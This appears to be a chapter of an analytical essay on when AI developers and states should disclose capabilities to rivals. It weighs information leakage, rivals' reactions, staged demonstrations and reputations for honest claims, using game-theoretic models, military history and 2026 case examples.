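A rival can store data it cannot yet interpret and analyze it later. The census tables did not change after the bureau published them, but by 2023 researchers could extract records that the bureau had thought safe. Daley argues that a state under inspection must therefore consider what a rival could infer from stored data "using tomorrow's systems". This is a serious concern for AI inspections because the rival's analysis tools improve along with the technology it is monitoring.

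The chain rule total includes everything that a rival with unlimited time and computing power could work out from the disclosures, so better analysis lets the rival extract more of that total but doesn't increase it. For example, someone who stores an encrypted message has nearly all the information in it from the first day, but can read it only if the cipher later fails.

Differential privacy is unusual in protecting against later analysis. As Dwork and Roth put it, nobody can increase the privacy loss by "sitting in a corner and thinking" about the published results, and the guarantee holds whatever other data becomes available. A zero-knowledge proof can offer similar protection, under stated assumptions. Most of what developers disclose, such as scores, papers, job advertisements and incident reports, has no such protection.

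However, many secrets lose their value before the rival can work them out. The schedule of a training run from two years ago may no longer be useful. Daley's list of what inspectors might learn includes facts that stay useful for longer, such as how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national-security work. A discloser can share information that will soon be out of date more freely than information about things it can't easily change.

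## How a rival reacts to what it learns

The same leak can erase a discloser's lead or barely affect it, depending on what the rival does next. A rival that learns it is behind may speed up its research, decide it can't win and give up, or look for a way to make the capability useless. Economists have modelled when competitors speed up or give up, while military strategists have written more about countermeasures.

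### A warning that also reveals progress

A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its model may want to warn the people who can defend against it. Competitors will hear the warning too, and they know that advanced projects find such capabilities more often. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory in this position.

In the model, anyone can verify the warning, but it proves only that the danger is real and includes no test scores or methods. Defenders respond with precautions such as patching software. The rival decides whether to keep to its planned pace or bring forward its next big investment. It gains more by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced, because catching up is then worth more. But the danger is also a reason not to rush, since an accident would hurt both the rival and the laboratory.

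In Ding's numerical example, speeding up after a warning lowers the competitor's payoff by 6 but raises it by 10 if the laboratory is advanced. The competitor will therefore speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced. Since 70 per cent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, the competitor would always speed up after a warning if they all had to publish.

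A laboratory can stay silent. A warning is worth 4 to it, minus the cost of preparing the report, which ranges from 0 to 12. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1.

If the competitor sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would publish a warning only if it cost less than 1 to prepare, and a less advanced laboratory only if it cost less than 3. Advanced laboratories would then publish only 44 per cent of the warnings, so the competitor would lose by speeding up. If the competitor never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often. The advanced laboratories' share of warnings would return to 70 per cent, and the competitor would again gain by speeding up.

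In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after 60.6 per cent of warnings. This keeps the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories at 60 per cent, the level at which the competitor is indifferent between speeding up and not. If reporting would cost 3, an advanced laboratory stays silent, while a less advanced one with the same evidence publishes. Of the laboratories with a danger to report, 18 per cent of the advanced ones do so, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

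Real companies don't make such decisions at random, but Ding shows that the model works in much the same way if competitors differ in what it costs them to speed up, perhaps because some have spare computing power. The laboratory doesn't know its competitor's cost, so the reaction is still random from its point of view.

If a warning is worth no more than 1 to a laboratory, all laboratories may stay silent, because a competitor would treat any warning as a sign of a large lead. Ding argues that this silence would be fragile, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain by giving a warning and the competitor should realise that.

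### Paying for warnings or sharing them privately

A government that wants more warnings could reward laboratories for publishing them. In the example, raising the value of a warning from 4 to 7 nearly doubles the number of warnings, but the competitor now speeds up after every one. The advanced share of published warnings rises only from 60 to 61 per cent, so a regulator who checked only the reports would miss the change in the competitor's behaviour.

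The extra warnings also make an accident more likely. Defenders' precautions lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a competitor that speeds up raises it by 4, so a warning reduces the risk only if the competitor speeds up in response less than 75 per cent of the time. Some reward can still help, and in this example the safest level of reward would make a warning worth about 2.5.

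Suppose a laboratory can also report confidentially to defenders. A confidential report is worth slightly less to the laboratory than a public warning, 3.75 instead of 4, because it reaches fewer defenders. With this option available, the competitor speeds up after only 8.3 per cent of public warnings.

| Value of a public warning | Advanced laboratories that report a danger | Other laboratories that report a danger | Public warnings after which the competitor speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
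|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8.3% | −0.159 |

The fall is so large because an advanced laboratory now loses only 0.25 by reporting privately, but loses 3 if a competitor speeds up. If the chance of a speed-up were above one in twelve, every advanced laboratory would report privately. The competitor would then realise that public warnings came only from less advanced laboratories, and would stop reacting to them.

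These figures depend on numbers that Ding chose for illustration, and they assume a confidential channel that never leaks. The channel helps a developer that wants to protect the public, but it can't convince a rival, which doesn't see what passes through it. To deter a competitor, a developer still has to speak openly.

### When the warnings keep coming

Ding's laboratory makes only one decision, but a staged discloser makes a series of them, which could change how the competitor reacts. In the example, the competitor starts out thinking there is a 22 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced. A warning raises this to 60 per cent, exactly the point at which speeding up breaks even. A second, equally informative warning would raise it to 89 per cent, and the competitor would certainly speed up.

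An advanced laboratory that foresaw this would have more reason to stop after one warning. But a second warning might matter less if it only described another flaw found by the same model. It might also reveal a greater danger and give the competitor more reason to be careful.

A competitor also learns more from silence after a long series of disclosures. In the example, silence lowers the competitor's estimate only slightly, from 22 to 20 per cent, because most silent laboratories have found nothing. After several warnings, the competitor might instead take silence as a sign that the laboratory has a lead to protect.

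Once a competitor has brought forward a particular investment, it can't do so again, so further warnings harm the laboratory less. The first disclosure may therefore do the most harm, even if it reveals very little. Making it smaller won't help much if any warning at all is enough to make the competitor invest early.

### When news of a lead makes a rival give up

In other models of research races, a firm does the opposite and reveals its progress to discourage its rival. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm can hide its first breakthrough or prove it without giving away the technology, as SpaceX does when it launches a rocket in public.

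Kocourek first models firms that can see each other's progress. If the firms are very patient and each one's initial effort counts as 100, a firm whose rival makes a breakthrough cuts its effort to about 70, because it will probably lose. If it then catches up, both firms raise their effort to about 186, because each is now one step from winning.

A firm with a secret breakthrough gains by revealing it to a rival that is still behind, but loses if the rival has already caught up. Revealing it also puts the firm at a disadvantage, because the rival will then never reveal its own progress. Kocourek finds that a firm reveals a breakthrough immediately only if the research is so hard that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If the research is easy, neither firm ever reveals anything. If the difficulty is in between, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first.

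In later work that Ding describes, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) analyse when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and co-authors (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. The feasibility encourages a rival and the leader's progress discourages it, and firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

Timing may also matter. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) considers a race in which nobody is sure that the project can work, and concludes that firms announce an early success but hide a late one. A rival in such a race would stop hearing about the leader's successes as the leader got close to finishing.

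Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials and found that drug companies invested less in a field of medicine after a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early trial there, and more after a weak rival did.

These results differ from Ding's largely because Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, which makes a bigger lead a more valuable target. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have the most reason to disclose their capabilities.

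The leading AI developers seem to be in Ding's situation. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which would be unlikely if one of them were years ahead. A developer that announces a breakthrough should expect such a close competitor to speed up. A smaller company without the computing power to compete might give up and use someone else's model.

A drug company that abandons one field can invest in another, but a government that fears losing its independence may have no comparable alternative. It might race even when its chances are poor, or attack while it still can.

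A rival might also slow down if both sides fear a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology that becomes dangerous if it gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms always race. When the danger is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. But in this equilibrium the follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader, so a leader that reveals its lead shouldn't expect the follower to slow down first.

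Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. If nobody can see a firm's progress until it releases a product, the firm can break the pause and build a larger lead before its rival responds. Disclosure can make a rival more willing to hold back, as long as both firms keep disclosing.

### Two reactions in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 resembled the warning in Ding's model, because it alerted defenders and competitors to the AI's strong ability to attack software. On 14 April, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. A week later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview.

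As Ding acknowledges, public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI had launched its programme in February and may already have planned to expand it. Giving more defenders access is also different from bringing forward a training run, which is the dangerous reaction in Ding's model. Anthropic had also published test results with its warning, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

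The cause is much clearer in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set a new model, which it had been training since 28 August, to work on all the prize problems that were still open. About 100 *agents*, copies of the model working together, first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes.

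The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and OpenAI published the proof three days later. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the work cost "millions of dollars". Altman explained why OpenAI did it by saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

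The rumours were exaggerated. They came from work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. A rumour that a result exists can therefore speed up a rival even if the result does not exist yet.

It is hard to know how much time the rumours saved. OpenAI says the new model's sudden improvement also inspired the effort, so it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later anyway.

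The rumours may also have leaked part of the method. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and that, after hearing about his work with Alpöge, it turned to the often-ignored versions with an outside force. OpenAI denied the allegations. It says that it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

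A developer that discloses in stages may have very little time to stop if the rival reacts badly. Here the rival went from hearing a rumour to having a proof in about four days. A developer that waited a month between steps would have learned of the reaction too late to act on it.

### Making the capability useless

A rival that can't catch up may still be able to defend itself. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) point out that a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some military capabilities depend on a weakness that the enemy would fix if it knew.

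In the 1960s, for example, the United States became very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by making its submarines quieter. But a secret ability could not deter Soviet leaders, who didn't know their submarines were vulnerable. After a spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviet Union developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even part of what it had lost.

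A countermeasure can also be a change in behaviour. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes how Soviet submarines moved closer to home as Western tracking improved. Their newer missiles had a longer range, so the submarines could stay in waters that Soviet ships and aircraft protected.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability that it could duplicate and that the adversary may be unable to counter. Suppose a capability would be worth 100 in a war, and revealing it now would bring a political gain of 30. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the adversary would counter it, the expected loss is 80, and the state should keep the secret. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20, and the state should reveal it. The state should also reveal it if the chance is 80 per cent but a substitute would do three-quarters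 of the job, because the expected loss is again 20.

Both conditions seem to have held in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The United States released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the shootdown. The interception was useful but not unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air-defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

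A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union see that American stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed it false information about how they worked. The CIA concluded in 1988 that Soviet knowledge of stealth might be helping to focus research on countermeasures, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth.

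An AI-discovered attack on a cipher is as easy to defeat as the submarine tracking, because a rival that believes the attack works can change ciphers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted people to change ciphers, so this reaction did them no harm. An intelligence agency secretly using the same attack would have lost the use of it. The software flaws behind Anthropic's hash ledger also lose their value to attackers as maintainers patch them.

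The model that finds such flaws is more like the tank, because even if a rival fixes every flaw it hears about, the model can look for others. Developers can therefore demonstrate a general ability to find flaws more safely than governments can reveal a particular attack they want to use.

### Provoking a reaction on purpose

Countermeasures cost money, so a state may want its rival to build them. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, argues that states conceal capabilities to delay a response and reveal them to provoke one. A state could reveal an abandoned project so that its rival wastes money on the same dead end. It could also show off a nearly obsolete weapon, or make a series of disclosures that lead the rival's bureaucracies to pursue conflicting priorities.

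Mahnken proposes weighing five things before revealing a capability: how much it matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to respond, how quickly the rival could produce a countermeasure, how much effort that would take, and how soon the discloser could take its own next step. An AI developer that expects to replace its model within months has less to lose by revealing details of the current one, since the rival's response may arrive after the model is out of date.

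Provoking a rival requires knowing it well, and Mahnken admits that the United States understands China and Russia less well today than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. A developer might hint at an approach it believes is a dead end, only for its competitor to make the approach work. Mahnken also suggests hinting at capabilities that may not exist. Doing this could divert a competitor's research for a while, but the developer would lose credibility once the competitor found out.

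States may also reveal a secret capability in order to end a crisis. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu model a confrontation between an aggressor and a defender in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They find three reasons to reveal such a capability. Revealing it can replace a direct military threat, make a reckless opponent more cautious, or offset defeats in another war that have made the state look weak. In each case, the rival revises its estimate of who would win a war and becomes more willing to back down.

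The damage from a disclosure depends largely on its timing. If a state reveals a capability too early, Jensen and colleagues warn, the rival can copy it or design a countermeasure. If the state waits too long, it loses the chance to influence the rival's decisions. A disclosure during a crisis does less immediate damage than one made years earlier, because the rival has little time to build anything. But a weak state also has the most to gain by bluffing during a crisis, so the rival will want stronger evidence when there is least time to check it.

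## When credibility grows faster than leakage

Leakage is measured in lost lead time and credibility as a probability, so a discloser can't subtract one from the other. It can instead set two limits: the confidence the rival needs before it will act, and the most lead time the discloser can accept losing. A series of demonstrations succeeds if the rival reaches that confidence before the discloser loses more than that amount of lead time.

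This section's running example uses assumed numbers. A developer is 12 months ahead of a rival. The rival gives the developer's claim a 20 per cent chance of being true and will act on it only once that chance reaches 95 per cent. Each demonstration is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the rival's odds that the claim is true. It also removes a fixed share of the remaining lead.

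| Demonstrations | Rival's belief | Lead left if each removes 5% | Lead left if each removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 1 | 43% | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 69% | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 87% | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 95% | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Four demonstrations are just enough. Together they shorten the developer's lead by 2.2 months if each removes 5 per cent of the remaining lead, and by 7.1 months if each removes 20 per cent.

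Suppose the developer can afford to lose 3 months, so that 75 per cent of its lead must survive. If *n* is the number of demonstrations it needs, then:

largest affordable share = 1 − 0.75^(1/*n*)

If the developer gives four demonstrations, each can remove at most about 6.9 per cent. If each removed 20 per cent, the developer could give only one, which would leave the rival at 43 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on how convincing each demonstration is. With a likelihood ratio of 9, two demonstrations would be enough, and each could remove at most 13 per cent of the lead. If the rival initially gave the claim a 5 per cent probability instead of 20, the developer would need six demonstrations with a ratio of 3, and each could remove at most 4.7 per cent. A series that works against an open-minded rival can therefore give away too much of the lead if the rival is more suspicious.

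### When the evidence runs out

Demonstrations often become less convincing as they overlap. Suppose each one carries half the log-evidence of the one before. *Log-evidence* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it adds across demonstrations while the ratios multiply. If the first ratio is 3, the next are 1.73, 1.32, 1.15 and so on.

Each demonstration adds half as much log-evidence as the one before, so the total can't exceed twice that of the first. Since the first demonstration triples the rival's odds, the whole series can raise them at most ninefold, from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 4, and the rival's belief never passes about 69 per cent.

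The leakage continues, however. At 5 per cent a step, the developer has lost 2.2 months after four demonstrations and 4.8 months after ten. With the fourth demonstration, the developer raises the rival's belief by three points and loses half a month. More of the same evidence will never raise that belief to 95 per cent, so the developer should switch to a different kind of evidence or stop.

### When the first step costs the most

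Suppose instead that the first disclosure shortens the developer's lead by 2 months and each later one shortens it by 0.1. All four together shorten it by 2.3 months, which is within the limit. A developer that stops after the first loses 87 per cent of that time, but the rival is only 43 per cent confident. The other three disclosures would raise the rival's confidence to 95 per cent and shorten the lead by only about nine more days.

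Existence leakage can produce this pattern, since a rumour alone was enough to start OpenAI working on the Millennium Prize problems. A developer that expects this should decide whether the whole series is worthwhile before it reveals anything, because the worst plan would be to make a small first disclosure and then back out.

After the first disclosure, the developer cannot recover the 2 months it has lost. It should then weigh the benefit of each further demonstration only against the 0.1 months it will lose by giving that demonstration.

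### The option to stop

The rival would end up with the same belief and the same information whether the developer showed all four demonstrations on the same day or one at a time. The advantage of staging is that the developer can stop partway.

Suppose each demonstration leaks one unit, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival will never reciprocate. If the developer shows everything at once, it always leaks 4 units. If it goes step by step and finds out after the first that the rival won't reciprocate, it leaks 1 unit in those cases and 4 in the rest:

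0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 units on average

The saving is the chance of stopping multiplied by the leakage that stopping avoids. It shrinks quickly if the bad news comes late. If the developer learned the truth only after the third demonstration, it would leak 3.6 units on average. A patient exploiter, who behaves well until the stakes are high, would cause this kind of delay. The option to stop also saves little when the first step loses the developer 2 months and each later step loses 0.1, because the average loss falls only from 2.3 months to 2.2.

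The developer can also stop early if the rival is satisfied. If a cooperative rival is equally likely to act after two, three or four demonstrations, the developer leaks 3 units on average to that rival. The overall average falls to 2.2 units when we include the 40 per cent chance that the developer stops after one demonstration.

Leakage per success is a better measure than average leakage, which a developer could reduce to zero by never disclosing anything. Showing everything at once leaks 4 units for a 60 per cent chance of success, or 6.7 units per success. The first staged plan leaks 2.8 units on average, or 4.7 per success. If the developer also gave up by mistake on one cooperative rival in ten after the first step, average leakage would fall to 2.6 units, but leakage per success would rise to 4.9.

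Staging also takes time, because the developer has to wait after each step to see how the rival responds. In a crisis, it may not have time to wait. If it can't observe the response at all, it gains little by waiting.

### Which demonstration should come first

Real demonstrations differ in how much they prove and how much they leak. Suppose the developer in the example can choose from these four, again with assumed numbers:

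| Demonstration | Likelihood ratio | Times it triples the odds | Lead lost, months | Triplings per month lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle the rival sets | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Publish a proof anyone can check | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Let outside experts test the model | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Explain the training method | 27 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

The rival needs four triplings to reach 95 per cent. A developer in a hurry might start with the strongest evidence and explain its training method, then solve a puzzle to bring the rival to 95 per cent, but it would lose 6.25 months. If it works down the table instead, the rival reaches 95 per cent after the expert tests, and the developer loses 2.75 months and never has to explain the method.

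The general rule is to start with the demonstration that provides the most log-evidence per unit of leakage. Suppose the developer stops after the puzzle and the proof, having tripled the odds three times for 1.25 months of leakage. Any other selection that leaked no more would have to replace some of that leakage with leakage from demonstrations further down the table, which provide less evidence per month. No other selection could therefore have been more convincing. The same argument applies wherever the developer stops, so the rule is most useful when the developer doesn't know how many demonstrations it will need.

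A developer that knows exactly what the rival needs can sometimes do slightly better than the rule. A rival that would act at 69 per cent needs only two triplings. The developer could provide both with the proof alone and lose 1 month, but under the rule it would solve the puzzle first and lose 1.25 months.

The developer also has to revise the ranking as the series goes on, because a second proof may be less convincing than the first, and a harmless detail may become revealing when combined with something already published. A leak that would happen whichever demonstration came first, such as revealing that the capability exists, shouldn't affect the order.

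### Waiting for a secret to age

If the rival would have found a method by itself in eight months, revealing the method today shortens the developer's lead by at most eight months, and revealing it six months from now shortens the lead by at most two. The developer may be just as far ahead overall in six months as it is today, because it will have newer secrets by then.

In the example, four demonstrations that each remove 20 per cent of the remaining lead shorten it by 7.1 months in total, far more than the developer can spare. If the developer waits nine months, until the rival is only three months from the same capability, the four demonstrations would shorten the lead by 1.8 months, and revealing everything would shorten it by at most 3.

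But waiting also weakens the evidence, because a bluffer is more likely to be able to demonstrate a capability that is about to become common. If each demonstration's likelihood ratio fell from 3 to 1.5, the developer would need eleven demonstrations instead of four.

A developer can gain credibility from a rare result without leaking it early by publishing a commitment hash while the result is still rare, then the result itself once rivals are close to finding it. The rival can then judge how impressive the result was when the hash was published. This doesn't help a developer that needs the rival to act immediately.

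Learning a method also doesn't give a rival the capability immediately. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a laboratory that instantly knew how to copy a competitor's innovations would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. It also expresses doubt that copying could make up for having a tenth of the competitor's computing power.

### How far behind the followers are

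Nobody publishes estimates of when a rival will discover a particular secret. The closest substitute is how long *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best *closed* models, which their developers keep on their own computers. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

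Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

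The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind. The model seemed only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing the results and some of them were not public. Developers can train a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

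The gap also depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, but matched a model from February at attacking software. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or program that users see). British and American government testers then found, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that the same model was significantly worse than the leaders at cyberattacks.

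Researchers disagree about whether followers are catching up faster. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In December 2026, AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

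Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 and 6 months to match two later closed models, from the start of the period when companies began selling capable agents. They say the catch-up time halves with each generation, although these figures show a smaller fall. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that the average gap had grown slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

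Most of these estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months, but they cover only released models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A rival may therefore be months further behind a leader's unreleased models, though followers also take time to release their own.

Catch-up times are also measured from the leader's release, when followers learn that something is possible and can begin to study it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had shown it was possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A capability that nobody has announced could stay secret for longer than these cases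 suggest.

The period when credibility grows faster than leakage could also be much shorter if the rival is another leading laboratory. For example, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both about to release proofs of VP ≠ VNP, either could have told the other that a proof existed while giving up very little.

This uncertainty is large enough to change the developer's decision. If its lead is 4 months rather than the assumed 12, four demonstrations that each remove 20 per cent of the remaining lead will shorten it by 2.4 months, which is within the developer's 3-month limit. If the lead is 8 months, they will shorten it by 4.7 months. A developer that can't tell which estimate is right could wait three months before starting the demonstrations. Even on the longer estimate, the rival would then be five months from the same capability, and the demonstrations would shorten the lead by just under 3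 months.

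## Whether a reputation for honest claims can replace proof

A discloser that the rival already trusts doesn't need to demonstrate anything. It can announce that it has found an attack on a cipher without revealing the details. The rival then has to judge whether the discloser would lie about something so important.

### What an honest record proves

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how this kind of trust grows and how a sender can exploit it. A sender repeatedly tells a receiver things the receiver can check only afterwards. The sender may be a friend who wants the receiver to decide well or an enemy who wants the opposite, and the receiver can judge which only by the sender's past conduct. An enemy loses its influence once the receiver catches it lying, so it tells the truth about minor matters and saves its lie for an important one.

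Suppose an enemy gains 1 by lying about a minor matter and loses 1 by telling the truth. An important matter will come up in ten periods, and a lie about that would gain 30. Each period of delay reduces the value of a gain or loss by a tenth. In today's terms, the enemy loses 6.5 by making ten truthful reports and gains 10.5 from the later lie, so it gains about 4 by waiting and only 1 by lying now. If the important matter were forty periods away, the later lie would be worth 0.4 today, and the enemy would lie immediately.

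The rival should therefore ask whether a dishonest developer would also have made each true statement. Suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that a developer is honest, and the developer makes ten minor claims that turn out to be true. If a dishonest developer would have had a 95 per cent chance of telling the truth each time, the ten claims raise the rival's confidence that the developer is honest to only 29 per cent.

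Suppose instead that the developer admits three embarrassing failures, and that a dishonest developer would have hidden each one three times in four. Each admission has a likelihood ratio of 4, and together they raise the rival's confidence to 94 per cent. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale in November 2026, when it reduced its published totals of software flaws. But admissions lose their value as evidence if they become a routine way to win trust, because an enemy planning a large enough lie will make them too.

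### How large a lie a reputation can deter

A developer that makes repeated claims has something to lose by lying. Suppose being believed is worth 1 to it in each period, and its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a gain of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now. If the rival catches it in a lie and never believes it again, the developer loses:

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

If the rival is certain to catch a lie, the developer will tell the truth unless it would gain more than 9 by lying. If the rival catches only half of all lies, the expected loss from lying is 4.5, so the developer will lie for any gain above that.

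Delay weakens the deterrent further. A developer that keeps its credibility for five more periods before the rival finds out loses only 5.3. The deterrent also weakens if the race may end soon. With a 20 per cent chance in each period that the race ends and credibility stops mattering, the effective discount factor falls to 0.72 and the loss to 2.6.

| Chance that the rival catches the lie | Largest gain deterred if it finds out at once | If it finds out five periods later | If it finds out at once, but the race may end |
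|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The rival can also compare what the developer would gain by lying with what it would lose. If the loss would be larger, the rival can believe the claim without proof. Otherwise, it should ask for evidence.

Suppose a false claim to have a much stronger model would persuade the rival to give up, and the resulting lead would be worth 2 in every period from now on. The lie would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, which is more than any of the losses in the table. A developer might therefore be believed about a software flaw but not about a decisive advance, however good its record.

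A developer has more to lose from lying if several audiences hear the same claims. If the trust of its customers, investors and regulators is worth 3 per period in total, and exposure would end all of that trust, the developer loses 27 by telling a lie that is sure to come out. A secret government programme has few such audiences and may be able to hide its lies for decades.

### Why good reputations fade

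These calculations assume that the rival can tell a lie from the truth by checking. In practice, an honest developer sometimes makes mistakes that look like lies, and a dishonest one sometimes gets away with lying. Economists call this *imperfect monitoring*. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player cannot keep up a false reputation forever under these conditions.

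Suppose 5 per cent of an honest developer's claims appear to be false, and 20 per cent of a dishonest developer's. If the rival is 99 per cent sure that a developer is honest, one apparent falsehood lowers its confidence only to 96 per cent. If the rival started out 60 per cent sure, its confidence would fall to 27 per cent. A developer with an excellent reputation therefore loses very little by telling one lie, which makes lying tempting. If it keeps lying, a rival that began 99 per cent sure will typically be only 50 per cent sure after about 33 claims.

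This gives an AI developer's rival only limited reassurance. If the developer makes four important claims a year, it will take about eight years to make 33, and the contest may be over by then. The theorem also applies only to behaviour that a player would not keep up if everyone knew its true motives. It doesn't rule out a lasting reputation for honesty about small things, where honesty is in the developer's interest anyway. But in those cases the rival could have trusted the developer because of its incentives alone.

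Perhaps no developer is honest by nature. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) models a seller who always gains by betraying a buyer's trust. The buyer doesn't know how much she gives up by being honest, which is her only secret. If he gains *b* when she is honest and loses *c* when she isn't, he will trust her when the chance that she will be honest is at least *c* / (*b* + *c*). A rival that gains 1 by acting on a true claim and loses 3 by acting on a false one would need at least a 75 per cent chance that the claim is true.

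A patient seller then builds up trust and repeatedly exploits it by lying. In the equilibria that are best for her, she is honest almost exactly as often as buyers require, unless what she gives up by being honest is the highest or lowest possible. In the example, she would tell about one lie for every three truths. Each buyer in the basic model deals with her only once, though he sees her whole history. A rival that dealt with the same developer for years might demand more, but a good average would still not guarantee that the next claim is true.

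The developer may also control its own record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a player who can erase evidence of bad conduct. A longer clean record improves the player's reputation, but it also makes the player behave well less often and gives it more reason to erase a lapse. One more good entry adds little to a long record, and a bad one would do more damage. Copies held by outsiders are therefore better evidence than a history on the developer's own website.

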